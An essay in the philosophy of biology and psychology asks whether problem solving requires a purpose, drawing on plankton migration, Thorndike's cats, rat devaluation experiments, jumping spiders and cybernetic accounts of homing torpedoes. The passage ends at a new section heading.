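# Does Solving a Problem Require Having a Purpose?

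## What counts as a problem, a purpose and an explanation

Problem solving is getting from a present situation to one that counts as success when no way of getting there is readily available. Psychologists study it in people and other animals, and computer scientists have written programs to do it since the 1950s. Biologists sometimes describe slime moulds, and even evolution, as finding solutions. A person who solves a problem usually wants something, and mentioning that want helps to explain what the person did. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how much of this applies to rats, slime moulds and machines, and about whether an explanation of success has to mention a purpose.

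A woman with a printed maze and a pencil tries a few passages, backs out of two dead ends and draws a line to the exit. A rat in a wooden maze with the same layout blunders into the dead ends for several days, and after that it runs straight to the food at the far end. A programmer gives a computer the layout as a grid of open and blocked squares. The program marks every open square one step from the entrance, then every unmarked open square one step from those, and so on until it marks the exit. It then traces the marks backwards and prints the shortest path. In ordinary English, all three have solved the maze. But the woman wanted to reach the exit, the rat presumably wanted food and may have had no notion of an exit, and it is hard to say what, if anything, the program wanted.

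### Problems, and whose they are

In *Problem Solving*, the psychologists Öllinger and Goel (2010) describe problem solving as bridging the gap between an initial state and a desired one when the individual knows no ready-made strategy for doing so. In their example, 3 × 4 is not a problem for most adults, because they recall the answer. It is a problem for a seven-year-old who is learning to multiply and must work through rules to reach the answer. A two-year-old has no problem either, because the child does not understand the question.

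So whether something is a problem depends on what the solver already knows. If the woman with the pencil did the same maze yesterday and remembers the route, she is not solving it today. A program that stores the route in a table and prints it on request is not solving the maze either.

If every problem includes a "desired" state, as in that definition, then anything that has a problem of its own must have desires, whatever we find by studying rats or programs. A more neutral definition is that a problem consists of a present situation, a condition that would count as success, and no immediately available way to get from one to the other. This leaves open whether the success condition comes from the solver or from someone else, such as an experimenter.

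A problem that the solver has is different from a problem that an observer sets or sees. An experimenter sets a rat the problem of getting through a maze to food. The rat's own problem, if it has one, is more likely to be hunger. A rat that climbs over the wall and eats the food has solved its own problem but not the experimenter's. Observers can also see problems where nobody has set any. Rain running down a hillside reaches the valley by a fairly direct route, and an engineer might see a routing problem there, but the water does not have one.

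### Four senses of "purpose"

In the most general sense, a purpose is an end that something is done for. People who use the word may be making any of four different claims.

They may mean a *selected function*, the effect for which natural selection, learning or design has kept a trait or a device. A stag's antlers, for example, are for fighting rivals. Antlers do not pursue anything, so it makes sense to ask what they are for but not what their goal is, as Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*.

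A *regulated end* is a state that a system reaches or returns to despite disturbances, because it corrects its own deviations. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in which the human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. The kidneys pass more water after a person drinks a litre of it and less after heavy sweating. Accounts of purpose as feedback start from cases like this.

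A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps to select the actions that lead to it. Someone who looks for scissors in the kitchen, finds the drawer empty and tries the study has such a goal. The state need not be conscious, and the outcome need not be attainable, since there may be no scissors in the house. Okasha gives the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The fish still seems to be heading somewhere, but it is hard to say where if we analyze its behavior only in terms of feedback.

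Finally, an *end that matters to the system* is an outcome that is good or bad for the system itself. Cool air matters in this way to a dog shut in a hot car. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees also has an end, in the regulated sense, but the warmth is good for the people in the room and, as far as anyone can tell, neither good nor bad for the thermostat.

The thermostat also has an *assigned purpose*, which it serves because someone else built or instructed it to. A machine can have an assigned purpose whether or not it represents a goal internally. A hammer serves its owner's purpose without containing anything that represents a nail. A satellite navigator also serves its owner's purpose, but it stores a destination and uses it to choose each turn, which looks like a represented goal. The maze program falls somewhere between them. It stores the position of the exit but uses it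 only to stop the search, not to choose which square to mark next.

### Wright's plankton

The same behaviour can have different ends under two of these senses. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 described freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Okasha reports that Wright took the goal of this movement to be keeping the light around the animals roughly constant, and thought experiments with artificial lamps could establish this. A lamp changes the light but, at least for a while, not the oxygen, so animals that follow the lamp must be tracking light. Wright held that the function of the movement, however, is to keep the oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. In the terms used above, constant light is the regulated end and a constant oxygen supply is the selected function.

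Okasha accepts that light is the main cue but corrects the rest of the biology. Oxygen is unlikely to be why selection favoured the movement, and the leading candidate is avoiding predators. Recent fieldwork fits this correction. Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton*, describe light as the main immediate influence on the migration and say the animals go down by day to escape sight-hunting predators and harmful ultraviolet. They sampled a German lake on four nights in 2022 and found more than 3 milligrams of oxygen per litre at every depth, so a shortage could not have driven the animals' movement. These measurements don't support Wright's version, although four nights in one lake cannot show what happened to the animals' ancestors, and a selected function depends on that history.

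Wright's philosophical point also needs some repair. He thought that a behaviour's function could either accompany its goal or be a later consequence of it. Okasha doubts the second possibility. Suppose a behaviour brings about a goal, and the goal in turn brings about some benefit. If the benefit raises the animal's fitness, then so does the goal, and the goal could equally well be called the function. The goal and the function are clearly distinct only when the benefit accompanies the goal without resulting from it.

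By that standard, predator avoidance is a less clean example than Wright's oxygen. Fish that hunt by sight see less in dim water, so the dimness helps to cause the safety. Protection from ultraviolet is a better example, to the extent that the animals respond to visible light, because ultraviolet arrives with visible light and is not an effect of it. Even in the predator case, though, different facts make the two attributions true. An experimenter could establish the regulated end with a lamp and a tank, but that kind of experiment would not show why earlier generations of plankton survived.

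"Constant light" is also a slightly too simple description. According to *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche*, migrating plankton commonly stay below the depth at which light reaches some threshold, which suggests an upper limit more than a fixed value. An internal daily clock also partly controls the movement. Dickerson and colleagues add that hunger or warmer water may make an animal tolerate more light and delay its descent, so a regulated end can shift with the animal's state. None of this requires a crustacean under a millimetre long to have an inner representation of a fish.

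### Three questions about a success

When something succeeds, one can ask what caused the success, what would best predict its behaviour in new conditions, and whether the word "solves" applies to it. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

Worries about purpose in science have mostly concerned causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, talk of purposes has aroused suspicion partly because it seems to bring in a special life-force, or to let a future outcome cause a present event. A rat's arrival at the exit of a maze cannot cause the turns it took to get there. One response was to do without purposes altogether. Krohs (2023) recounts in *Function* that behaviourist psychologists redescribed apparently purposive behaviour as behaviour that conditioning had made more probable. Biologists found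 the complete ban on purposive language unconvincing and later dropped it. The worry about backwards causes doesn't require a ban either, because selection happened in the past, and a deviation that a system corrects, or a representation that it acts on, exists before the action.

A purpose-free explanation accounts for success by mechanism, physical law or learning history, without mentioning any purpose of the solver. The maze program's success can be fully explained this way, because the code and the layout determine every mark the program makes. To explain what caused the success, we don't need to add that the program wanted to get out.

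A person can predict what a program will do without following its code. If someone redraws the maze, a person who knows only that the program finds the shortest way to the exit can look at the new layout and say which path it will print. This prediction relies on goal attribution, an observer's statement that a system is pursuing a particular goal. Goal attribution can be useful even when the observer knows that a complete mechanical explanation exists.

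Explaining behaviour by a purpose can also mislead. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which makes detours around obstacles, loses sight of its prey on the way and appears to have planned the route. On the psychologist Louise Barrett's account of the experiments, the spider plans nothing and chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb, based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. In ordinary surroundings, "it is trying to reach the prey" and "it follows horizontal lines" predict much the same path. If an experimenter laid out lines that led away from the prey, only the second would predict that the spider would follow them.

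*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) proposes a formal measure of goal-directedness, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. Its running example is a mouse that may or may not be after some cheese. Roughly, the mouse is goal-directed towards the cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it chooses the best ones for getting cheese. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the single best move scores highest.

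Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure depends heavily on how the observer describes the goal. Without the cheese, no move is better than any other, and they note that the measure then gives a score of zero both to a mouse searching in vain and to one just strolling about. Even when there is cheese, a single successful run doesn't show whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, or whether it wants to eat now or later. They conclude that such a score measures how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure of goal-directedness. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the broader claim that whether a system is pursuing a goal depends on a prior, arbitrary choice of what counts as meaningful pursuit.

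"Arbitrary" seems too strong a word for predictions. Two observers may start with different ideas of what the mouse wants, but once someone moves the cheese or swaps it for another piece, one observer may well predict the next run better than the other. The charge of arbitrariness is stronger against the word "solves", because more runs can't show that any one standard for using the word is correct.

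Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, asked that a theory of problem solving predict a solver's performance and explain the processes and mechanisms behind it. A theory could do both for the maze program without settling whether the program deserves credit for solving the maze. It would count against the program if it had looked up the route in a table, or had reached the exit by random moves that would fail in most other mazes. But if the mechanism is sound and works on any layout, people who agree about every line of the code can still disagree about whether the program solves mazes. Some will say that "solves" only ever meant reliable success across many mazes. Others will reply that nothing counts as success for the program itself, only for whoever wanted the path, so the solving belongs to the user.

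A claim that a cat, a torpedo or a chess program has solved a problem therefore leaves several questions open. Who set the problem, and does the solver have its own success condition, which might differ? How much of the success can mechanism, physical law or learning history explain without reference to a purpose? What does attributing a goal add, and does it lead an observer to expect anything that knowing the mechanism would not? If the system has a purpose, in which sense does it have one, given that even a water flea can have two kinds of purpose and quite possibly lack a third?

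## Cats in puzzle boxes and rats at levers

In June 1898, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published a study of how cats get out of boxes (Clark, 2019). In the reprint, *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he begins by complaining that most books about animal minds are "a eulogy of animals". He points out that dogs get lost all the time and nobody reports it, but when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads at once. He wanted to study ordinary animals with known histories in repeated trials. His results led him to explain problem solving without mentioning a goal, and psychologists spent much of the following century looking for ways to test that explanation.

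### Cat 12 in box A

Thorndike built more than a dozen boxes for his cats, most of them about 20 inches long and 12 high. In most, a weight pulled the door open as soon as the cat loosened a bolt. In box A the cat could do this by clawing or biting a wire loop at the front. In box C it had to turn a wooden button, and box K required three separate acts. Thorndike put a hungry cat inside, left food outside in view and timed the escape. If the cat had not escaped after ten or fifteen minutes, he took it out unfed.

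Thorndike used twelve cats, between three and nineteen months old. Most of them squeezed at every opening, bit the bars and clawed at anything loose, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a break. Eventually a paw caught the loop. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out of box A the first time, then 30, 90 and 60. By the tenth trial it needed 11 seconds, and its last four escapes took 8, 6, 6 and 7 seconds.

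In Thorndike's explanation, confinement sets off instinctive movements, one of which happens to open the door. The pleasure that follows "stamps in" the connection between the sight of the box's interior and that movement, while the useless movements fade. He later called this principle the law of effect: responses followed by a satisfying result become more likely in the same situation. The cat doesn't need to think of the door, the food or the loop's connection to the bolt. Some outcomes have to be good for the cat, but the pleasure comes after the movement, and the cat need not be aiming at it. Later psychologists removed pleasure from the explanation by replacing "satisfying" with "reinforcing".

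Thorndike took the gradual fall in escape times as evidence against reasoning. A person who worked out what the loop did would presumably get out quickly from then on, but cat 12's third escape took three times as long as its second. The fall was not always gradual, however. In the box with a lever, and in another where the cat had to reach out and pull a string, Thorndike found that some cats came close to learning the act from a single success. He attributed the difference to how simple the act was and how closely the cat was attending to it. He may be right, but we would also expect a cat that understood what the act did to learn it in one trial, so the shape of the curve alone can't show whether a cat reasoned.

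The law of effect also explains less of the problem solving than it seems to. If a problem exists only while the solver has no ready way to succeed, cat 12 solved box A on its first trial and had no problem left by the twenty-fourth. The law explains why the cat repeated the successful movement, but not how it first hit on it. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes what this meant for the behaviourists who followed Thorndike. If all behaviour comes from past associations, an animal in a wholly unfamiliar situation can only act at random, and problem solving, defined as doing better than random action, can't be a real process.

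Thorndike attributed most of a cat's activity in a new box to heredity and some of it to experience, so its behavior was not entirely random. A cat that had clawed its way out of several boxes clawed more and tried less to squeeze out of the next one. Heredity and experience both improve a cat's chances of escaping, even if it doesn't understand the new box.

Box Z had no mechanism for the cat to work, so Thorndike opened it himself whenever the cat licked itself or, for other cats, scratched itself. The cats learned this too, although licking has no natural connection with opening a door. Over time the licks shrank, until some cats only turned their heads quickly and moved their tongues once or twice. If Thorndike did not open the box, the cat didn't repeat the feeble lick at once, as it would have repeated a press on a latch that failed to open the door. He admitted that he could explain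 neither fact. The licks may have shrunk because the cats were doing the minimum to get out, which would suggest a goal, or because Thorndike rewarded smaller and smaller licks by accepting them. But if the cats were licking in order to get out, it is odd that they didn't try again at once when the door stayed shut.

It is not obvious what the cats wanted. Thorndike meant food to be the reward, but he observed that most cats paid little attention to it and seemed to be struggling against confinement. Two cats, one old and one sluggish, hardly struggled until he had let them out and fed them a few times.

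### The pole and the people watching

Thorndike thought one advantage of his method was that it "frees the animal from any influence of the observer". The history of a later puzzle box gives some reason to doubt this. Edwin Guthrie and George Horton built a box with a transparent wall and an upright pole that opened the door when a cat pushed it. In their 1938 film record, *Cats in a puzzle box*, each cat drops most of its needless movements and ends up pushing the pole in its own fixed way. Their 1946 book described about 800 escapes.

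Guthrie thought even the law of effect assumed too much. On his theory, an animal repeats whatever it last did in a situation, and reward matters only because it takes the animal out of the situation before it can do something else. A cat that backs into the pole and gets out will back into the pole next time. The cats' fixed and rather pointless ways of escaping seemed just what this theory predicted.

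In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard offered a much simpler explanation in *Dr. Guthrie and Felis Domesticus*. Cats greet people by rubbing their heads and flanks against things, and Guthrie and Horton had been sitting where the cats could see them. Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box where rubbing the pole brought no reward. The cats rubbed it only when a person was in view.

So the movement that opened the door may have been unrelated to escape. In that case, an observer who thought the cat was trying to escape would have been wrong, and so would a learning theorist who attributed the form of the movement to past escapes. If the movement had a purpose, it was social, and the cat solved the experimenters' problem as a side effect.

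It is less clear how far the finding applies to Thorndike's experiments. A cat could open box A by rubbing against the loop in the right way, and Thorndike was present to time it, so the rubbing could have been a greeting. But greeting would not explain why cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape at first and 7 at the end, or why some cats learned to scratch themselves and others to lick themselves. The finding does not undermine his learning curves, though his claim about the observer looks too confident.

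### A maze without food

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, accepted the behaviourists' rule that psychology should rest on observable behaviour, but he thought purpose was observable. In his view, an animal behaves purposively when it persists until it reaches some end and learns to reach that end more efficiently. Thorndike could have accepted this definition, since his cats did both. But Tolman also claimed that rats learn what leads to what, and that they can learn it without being rewarded for any particular movement.

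In 1930 he and Charles Honzik tested this in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*. Hungry rats ran a maze with fourteen choice points once a day, and the experimenters counted an error each time a rat entered a blind alley. One group always found food at the end. A second group never found food, and the experimenters took those rats out when they reached the end. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on.

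The rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors, while the rats that never got any improved only a little. The third group did no better than the unfed rats for eleven days. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, it made about as few errors as the rats that had been fed from the start. The unfed rats showed no such drop, so another day's practice was not enough to produce it. The regularly fed rats had needed many rewarded runs to reach the same level. If each reward strengthens the turns that came before it, the third group should have needed many rewarded runs too.

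Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

Defenders of the law of effect replied that even the "unrewarded" rats got some reward, since being lifted out of a maze and returned to a home cage is probably pleasant for a rat. Some correct turns could therefore have been gaining strength from the first day, which fits the small improvement of the rats that never got food. This reply explains how the rats could have learned something before day 12, but not why they made so little use of it until then. Clark Hull, the leading theorist on this side, could explain the delay with the distinction he drew in his later work between the strength of a habit and the incentive that brings it out. The theory then fits the result, but it requires something in the rat at the start of the maze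 to reflect the food at the end, which is a good part of what Tolman had been asking for.

Another weakness of the experiment as a test of goals is that the rats ate in the maze at the end of a run, so the food could have reinforced the turns they had just made. In a cleaner test, the experimenter would change the outcome's value to the animal while the animal was not performing the action.

### Making the food worthless

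The devaluation test does this. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson at Cambridge reported a standard version in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*.

During initial training, hungry rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever. A second kind arrived from time to time whatever the rats did, so every rat ate both kinds in the same box.

The experimenters then removed the lever and taught each rat to avoid one of the two kinds of pellet. After the rat ate that kind, they injected the rat with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and after a few such pairings it stopped eating those pellets. For some rats this was the kind they had earned by pressing the lever, and for the others it was the free kind. All the rats had been ill equally often, so sickness alone could not explain any difference between the groups.

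Finally the lever came back, but pressing it now produced no pellets of either kind. This matters because if pressing had still delivered the nauseating pellets, the rats might have stopped because each press had a nasty result, which the law of effect also predicts. With no pellets, a rat could treat the lever differently only by combining two things it had learned separately, namely that pressing brings this food and that this food is now horrible.

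The rats did combine what they had learned about the lever with their new aversion to the pellet. Those with an aversion to the pellet they had earned pressed less than those with an aversion to the free pellet. On a strict reading of the law of effect, the groups should not have differed, because pressing had brought both of them good food and nothing had happened since to weaken the connection between the lever and the press. But the rats did not stop pressing altogether, so habit may have played some part alongside the goal.

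The next year Adams showed that the result depends on how much practice the rat has had. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* he compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After 100 presses, rats whose food he had spoiled pressed less than rats whose food was still good. After 500, the two groups pressed about equally, even though the rats with spoiled food would no longer eat it.

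Before anyone spoils the food, these two rats look much the same. Each presses the lever and gets its pellet, so by any ordinary standard both have solved the problem of getting fed. But "it presses because it wants the pellet" explains the first rat's behavior much better than the second's, which now depends on its history of reward. The second rat's press still has a selected function, since learning preserved it because it brought food. But a represented goal no longer guides the press, or at least not one that responds to the food's value.

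Nobody knows which explanation fits cat 12, because Thorndike did not run a test of this kind. Spoiling the food might not have been the right test anyway. If the cat's aim was to get out, the experimenter would have had to make being outside unpleasant.

### A stored value and a computed one

A small calculation shows why the two rats behave differently. Suppose a press brings a pellet nine times out of ten and a good pellet is worth 1.

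A rat could decide whether to press a lever by keeping a single number for pressing and adjusting it after each attempt, moving it, say, a tenth of the way towards the value of what the press just brought. After enough practice the number settles around 0.9. It summarises how well pressing has gone, but it contains no information about pellets. Alternatively, the rat could keep the chance of a pellet (0.9) and the current value of a pellet (1) separately, and multiply them when the lever appears. The result is also 0.9, so both methods support pressing equally strongly.

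Now the experimenter makes the pellet disgusting, and its worth drops to 0. The computed value becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0 before the rat touches the lever again. The stored value stays at 0.9 until the rat presses the lever and gets nothing good. It falls to 0.81 after the first unrewarded press, about 0.73 after the second, and about 0.31 after the tenth. It would fall in the same way if the pellets were still delicious but the dispenser had run out, which is why the test compares groups and does not just look for a decline.

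Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan put the contrast roughly in these terms in 2005, borrowing it from the study of reward-trained machines, where engineers use both methods. They proposed that the brain also uses both and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. Using the stored number takes less effort than doing the computation, but the number is slow to correct, while the computation uses new information immediately. Only the computation requires the animal to represent the outcome.

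### Dickinson's two criteria

Dickinson later turned the results into a definition, which Okasha sets out and criticises. An action must meet two criteria to count as goal-directed and not merely habitual. The goal criterion, which the devaluation test checks, is that whether the animal performs the action depends on whether it currently wants the outcome. The instrumental criterion is that the action is sensitive to the causal relation between acting and getting the reward. If an experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn that.

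Wayne Hershberger's experiment in *An Approach Through the Looking-Glass* (1986) shows what the instrumental criterion adds. He gave chicks a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it. If a chick walked away from the bowl, the bowl followed and caught up. The chicks kept chasing it over many minutes of training. They didn't learn that their running drove the bowl away, even though the chase looked clearly goal-directed.

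Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha, following the philosopher Peter Carruthers among others, thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict. An animal needs knowledge of cause and effect to reason about what an action would get it, but it may not need that knowledge to act from something like a desire and something like a belief. The chicks' behaviour makes this objection quite plausible, since they may well have wanted the food and represented where it was, but been unable to override a strong tendency to run towards it.

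Okasha himself suggests that behaviour counts as goal-directed when it is so flexible and intelligent-seeming that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He concedes that this is vaguer. It also makes the classification depend on how inventive people have been in looking for other explanations, and Moore and Stuttard found one for a well-known result 33 years after the book came out. It seems better to keep Dickinson's criteria and be careful about what each one establishes. An animal that passes the goal criterion has a represented goal in the sense used here, and one that also passes the instrumental criterion knows something about how its own action brings about that goal.

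### How clean is the line?

The 100-press and 500-press rats suggest that actions begin as goal-directed and become habits with practice. Attempts to show this in people have mostly failed. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that volunteers who had pressed a button for snacks over three days kept pressing after they had eaten their fill of the snack, while volunteers with one day's training cut back. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failures to produce habits through longer training, two of them in direct attempts to repeat Tricomi's result. Four laboratories then ran a preregistered study together, which Eva Pool and colleagues published in 2022. They also found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis hinted that the effect might depend on how stressed people were, but a separate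 study would be needed to test this.

In rats, too, the change is not necessarily permanent. Michael Steinfeld and Mark Bouton (2021) gave rats moderate training in one chamber and then long training in another, until their pressing in the second chamber no longer depended on the value of the food. When they put the rats back in the first chamber, or in a completely new one, spoiling the food affected their pressing again. The rats still knew what the lever was for, but in the chamber where they had practised most, habit had kept that knowledge from guiding their pressing.

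The test is also limited because experimenters identify habits largely by the absence of an effect, which can have many causes. An animal that presses less for spoiled food must in some way be taking the outcome into account. But if it presses just as much, the stored-value explanation is only one possibility. The animal may not have connected the sickness with this particular food in this particular place, or it may be pressing for some other reason, as the cats were when they rubbed the pole.

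In *Habits Without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller and colleagues propose a model in which a habit grows stronger with repetition, whether or not reward follows. This is close to Guthrie's view. If they are right, the 500-press rat presses because it has pressed so often, not because it has stored an outdated estimate of how good pressing is. Neither explanation involves a representation of food, so the difference between them doesn't matter for the question of purpose.

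This leaves the original contrast intact, but it means that "goal-directed" and "habitual" describe what controls an action on a given occasion better than they describe a rat, or even a rat's lever pressing in general.

### The spider that loses sight of its prey

Levers are artificial, but the jumping spider *Portia*, a wild animal with a very small brain, shows some of the most striking apparent planning. Okasha, following Barrett, attributes its detours to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines.

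Good evidence supports such a rule. Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew reported in 1999 that *Portia labiata* scans along the horizontal parts of the possible routes before setting off, and that its scanning changes when its gaze reaches a gap. A spider that follows unbroken lines with its eyes and then heads where they lead will usually pick a route that works, without having to imagine itself walking along it.

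Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson reported a result that is harder to explain that way in *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators* (2016). They put a jumping spider on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. The boxes were too far away to reach by leaping, and the base of the tower was surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. So the spider had to climb down and take one of two walkways, and once it left the tower it could no longer see the prey. Sometimes it had to pass the wrong walkway to get to the right one. All fifteen spider-eating species they tested chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. Cross and Jackson concluded that the spiders were relying on a representation.

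A rule that uses only what the spider sees at each moment can't easily explain this, because the spider could see both walkways but not the prey. It must have remembered something from the top of the tower. That could be much less than a plan, perhaps just a direction or the look of the place where a promising line began. Okasha's statement that no planning goes on is therefore stronger than the evidence now allows, but "planned detours" may also be too strong.

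In an earlier study, Cross and Jackson tested whether *Portia* remembers what it is hunting. They let a spider watch a lure made from a dead prey spider, hid the lure behind a shutter for 90 seconds, and then raised the shutter on either the same kind of prey or a different kind. Fewer spiders leapt when the prey had changed. This suggests that the spider remembers something about the prey itself as well as the way to it. The study was not a devaluation test, because the new prey was in plain view when the spider decided whether to leap. In a devaluation test, an experimenter would make the prey worthless after the spider had chosen its route from the tower, without showing it the prey again, and see whether it still made the trip.

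## The homing torpedo and purpose as self-correction

A rat has a brain that could represent a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943) argued that a machine can have a purpose without anything like that. They called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful" because signals from the target correct its course. They thought scientists had been right to reject the idea of causes that come after their effects, but wrong to reject purpose along with it.

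The idea grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

Engineers had long been building devices that close such gaps. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces them to a water clock from Alexandria in the third century BC and explains the principle with a toilet tank. When the water level drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve shuts. The float and the water level affect each other, so the causes form a loop, but each cause still comes before its effect.

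### Looking only from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to study an object by its input and output alone. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object. They left out what the object is made of and how it works inside, so that the same analysis would apply to animals and machines. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings.

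That covers almost everything, so they divided behaviour into classes. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. Some feedback behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to.

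They did not think every machine is purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. People also use guns for a purpose, but a gun will fire just as well at random. In both cases people assign the purpose, and the machine's own behaviour isn't organised around it. A homing torpedo has both an assigned purpose and a regulated end.

They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, meaning feedback that reduces the error. This seems to conflict with their own classification, which includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the strike begins can alter the movement. They may have meant that some signal from the goal is needed at some point, and the snake did see the frog beforehand. But seeing it beforehand isn't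 negative feedback, because it can't correct the strike once it has begun. They also called a machine purposeful if someone had set it to hit a lamp, even if it couldn't detect light, and it's not clear how that machine differs from an aimed gun.

The biologist Ernst Mayr later took the more modest view that feedback makes goal-directed processes more precise but does not make them goal-directed. His view fits the case of the snake better.

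They also defended the word "purpose" by appealing to what goes on inside a person, which an observer can't see from outside. When we decide to drink, they argued, we select the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the muscles follow without our choosing each contraction. They called this purpose a physiological fact, and it may well be one.

### Halving the error

Feedback lets a homing torpedo correct its course. Suppose its nose points 40 degrees away from a stationary ship, and at each step it measures this error and turns through half of it. If we ignore, for simplicity, that the ship's direction changes faster as the torpedo gets close, the errors are 40, 20, 10, 5, 2.5 degrees and so on. If a wave knocks the torpedo back to 30 degrees off, the next errors are 15 and 7.5 degrees. The torpedo doesn't need to remember the wave, because each turn depends only on the present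 error.

Now let the ship move, so that its direction shifts 6 degrees further away between one correction and the next. Each new error is half the old one plus 6:

40, 26, 19, 15.5, 13.75, …

The errors approach 12 degrees and stay there, since half of 12 plus 6 is 12. The torpedo keeps turning after the ship but always lags behind it. Without feedback, even a torpedo that started with perfect aim would do worse, because its error would grow by 6 degrees at every step and reach 30 after five. If the torpedo instead predicted the ship's movement and turned an extra 6 degrees each time to allow for it, the error would go back to halving at every step.

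Too much correction can make the error grow. If the torpedo turns through *k* times its error, the next error for a stationary ship is (1 − *k*) times the present one. With *k* at 0.5, the error halves each time. With *k* at 1.5, the torpedo swings past the ship each time, but the errors still shrink, from 40 to −20, 10 and −5. With *k* at 2.5, they grow from 40 to −60, 90 and −135.

Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest. But when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The idea of a goal was useful here because it explains the swings, which otherwise look like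 disorder, as corrections that are too large.

### The philosopher's objections

Seven years later, the philosopher Taylor (1950) attacked the essay at almost every point in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their original essay.

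One of his complaints was that, on their definition, a still object such as a rock in a stream "behaves" if other things move around it. He was right about the definition, but the flaw matters little because the rock supplies no energy, so the next step of the classification excludes it.

His objection to "correlation" is stronger. Their definition of a goal uses the word without defining it, so Taylor took it in the ordinary sense of standing in some mutual relation. In that sense, a slate that falls off a roof reaches a definite correlation with the pavement. If nearly any outcome can count as a goal, only the words "may be interpreted" are left to distinguish purposeful behavior from any other kind. He suspected that people who name a machine's goal are quietly relying on human purposes, as when we say that the torpedo is after the ship because we know what torpedoes are for.

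This has a partial answer. Someone who had never heard of torpedoes could push one off course in various directions and find that it always turned back towards the ship. The slate doesn't correct its course if a gust of wind blows it sideways. So an observer can discover that there is a regulated end without knowing the designer's intentions, but may not be able to say exactly what that end is.

Taylor also imagined a torpedo tied by the nose to a ship that hauls it in. If the rope supplies all the pull, the torpedo's behaviour is passive, so the 1943 classification does not count it as purposeful, even though it reaches the ship and the rope corrects its deviations. If the torpedo instead has its own engine and the rope only pulls its nose round towards the ship, it passes every test, and it seems reasonable to accept that result. The rope is then a crude steering mechanism, and the torpedo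 and rope together form the self-correcting system.

The best-known passage in the reply, the epigraph to *The Engineering of Purpose*, describes a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver was a person or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls.

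In a single chase along one road, there may be no difference between a car whose driver is trying to hit a man and a car that steers by the man's outline. An engineer could describe both with the same equations. But suppose the driver hears over the radio that this is not the man they were looking for. The driver may brake, while the other car will carry on. This is much like the devaluation test. Rosenblueth and Wiener's method can detect the difference, because braking is behaviour, but their classification has no place for it. Both cars are active, purposeful and guided by feedback, and both may be predictive, yet only the car with a driver may stop because there is no longer any reason to hit the man.

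Taylor answered their reply with his own account, in which purpose depends on desire and belief. He used both words broadly. He thought that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. On this account, people can have purposes they aren't conscious of, but it isn't obvious that a torpedo can have a purpose.

### A marble in a bowl

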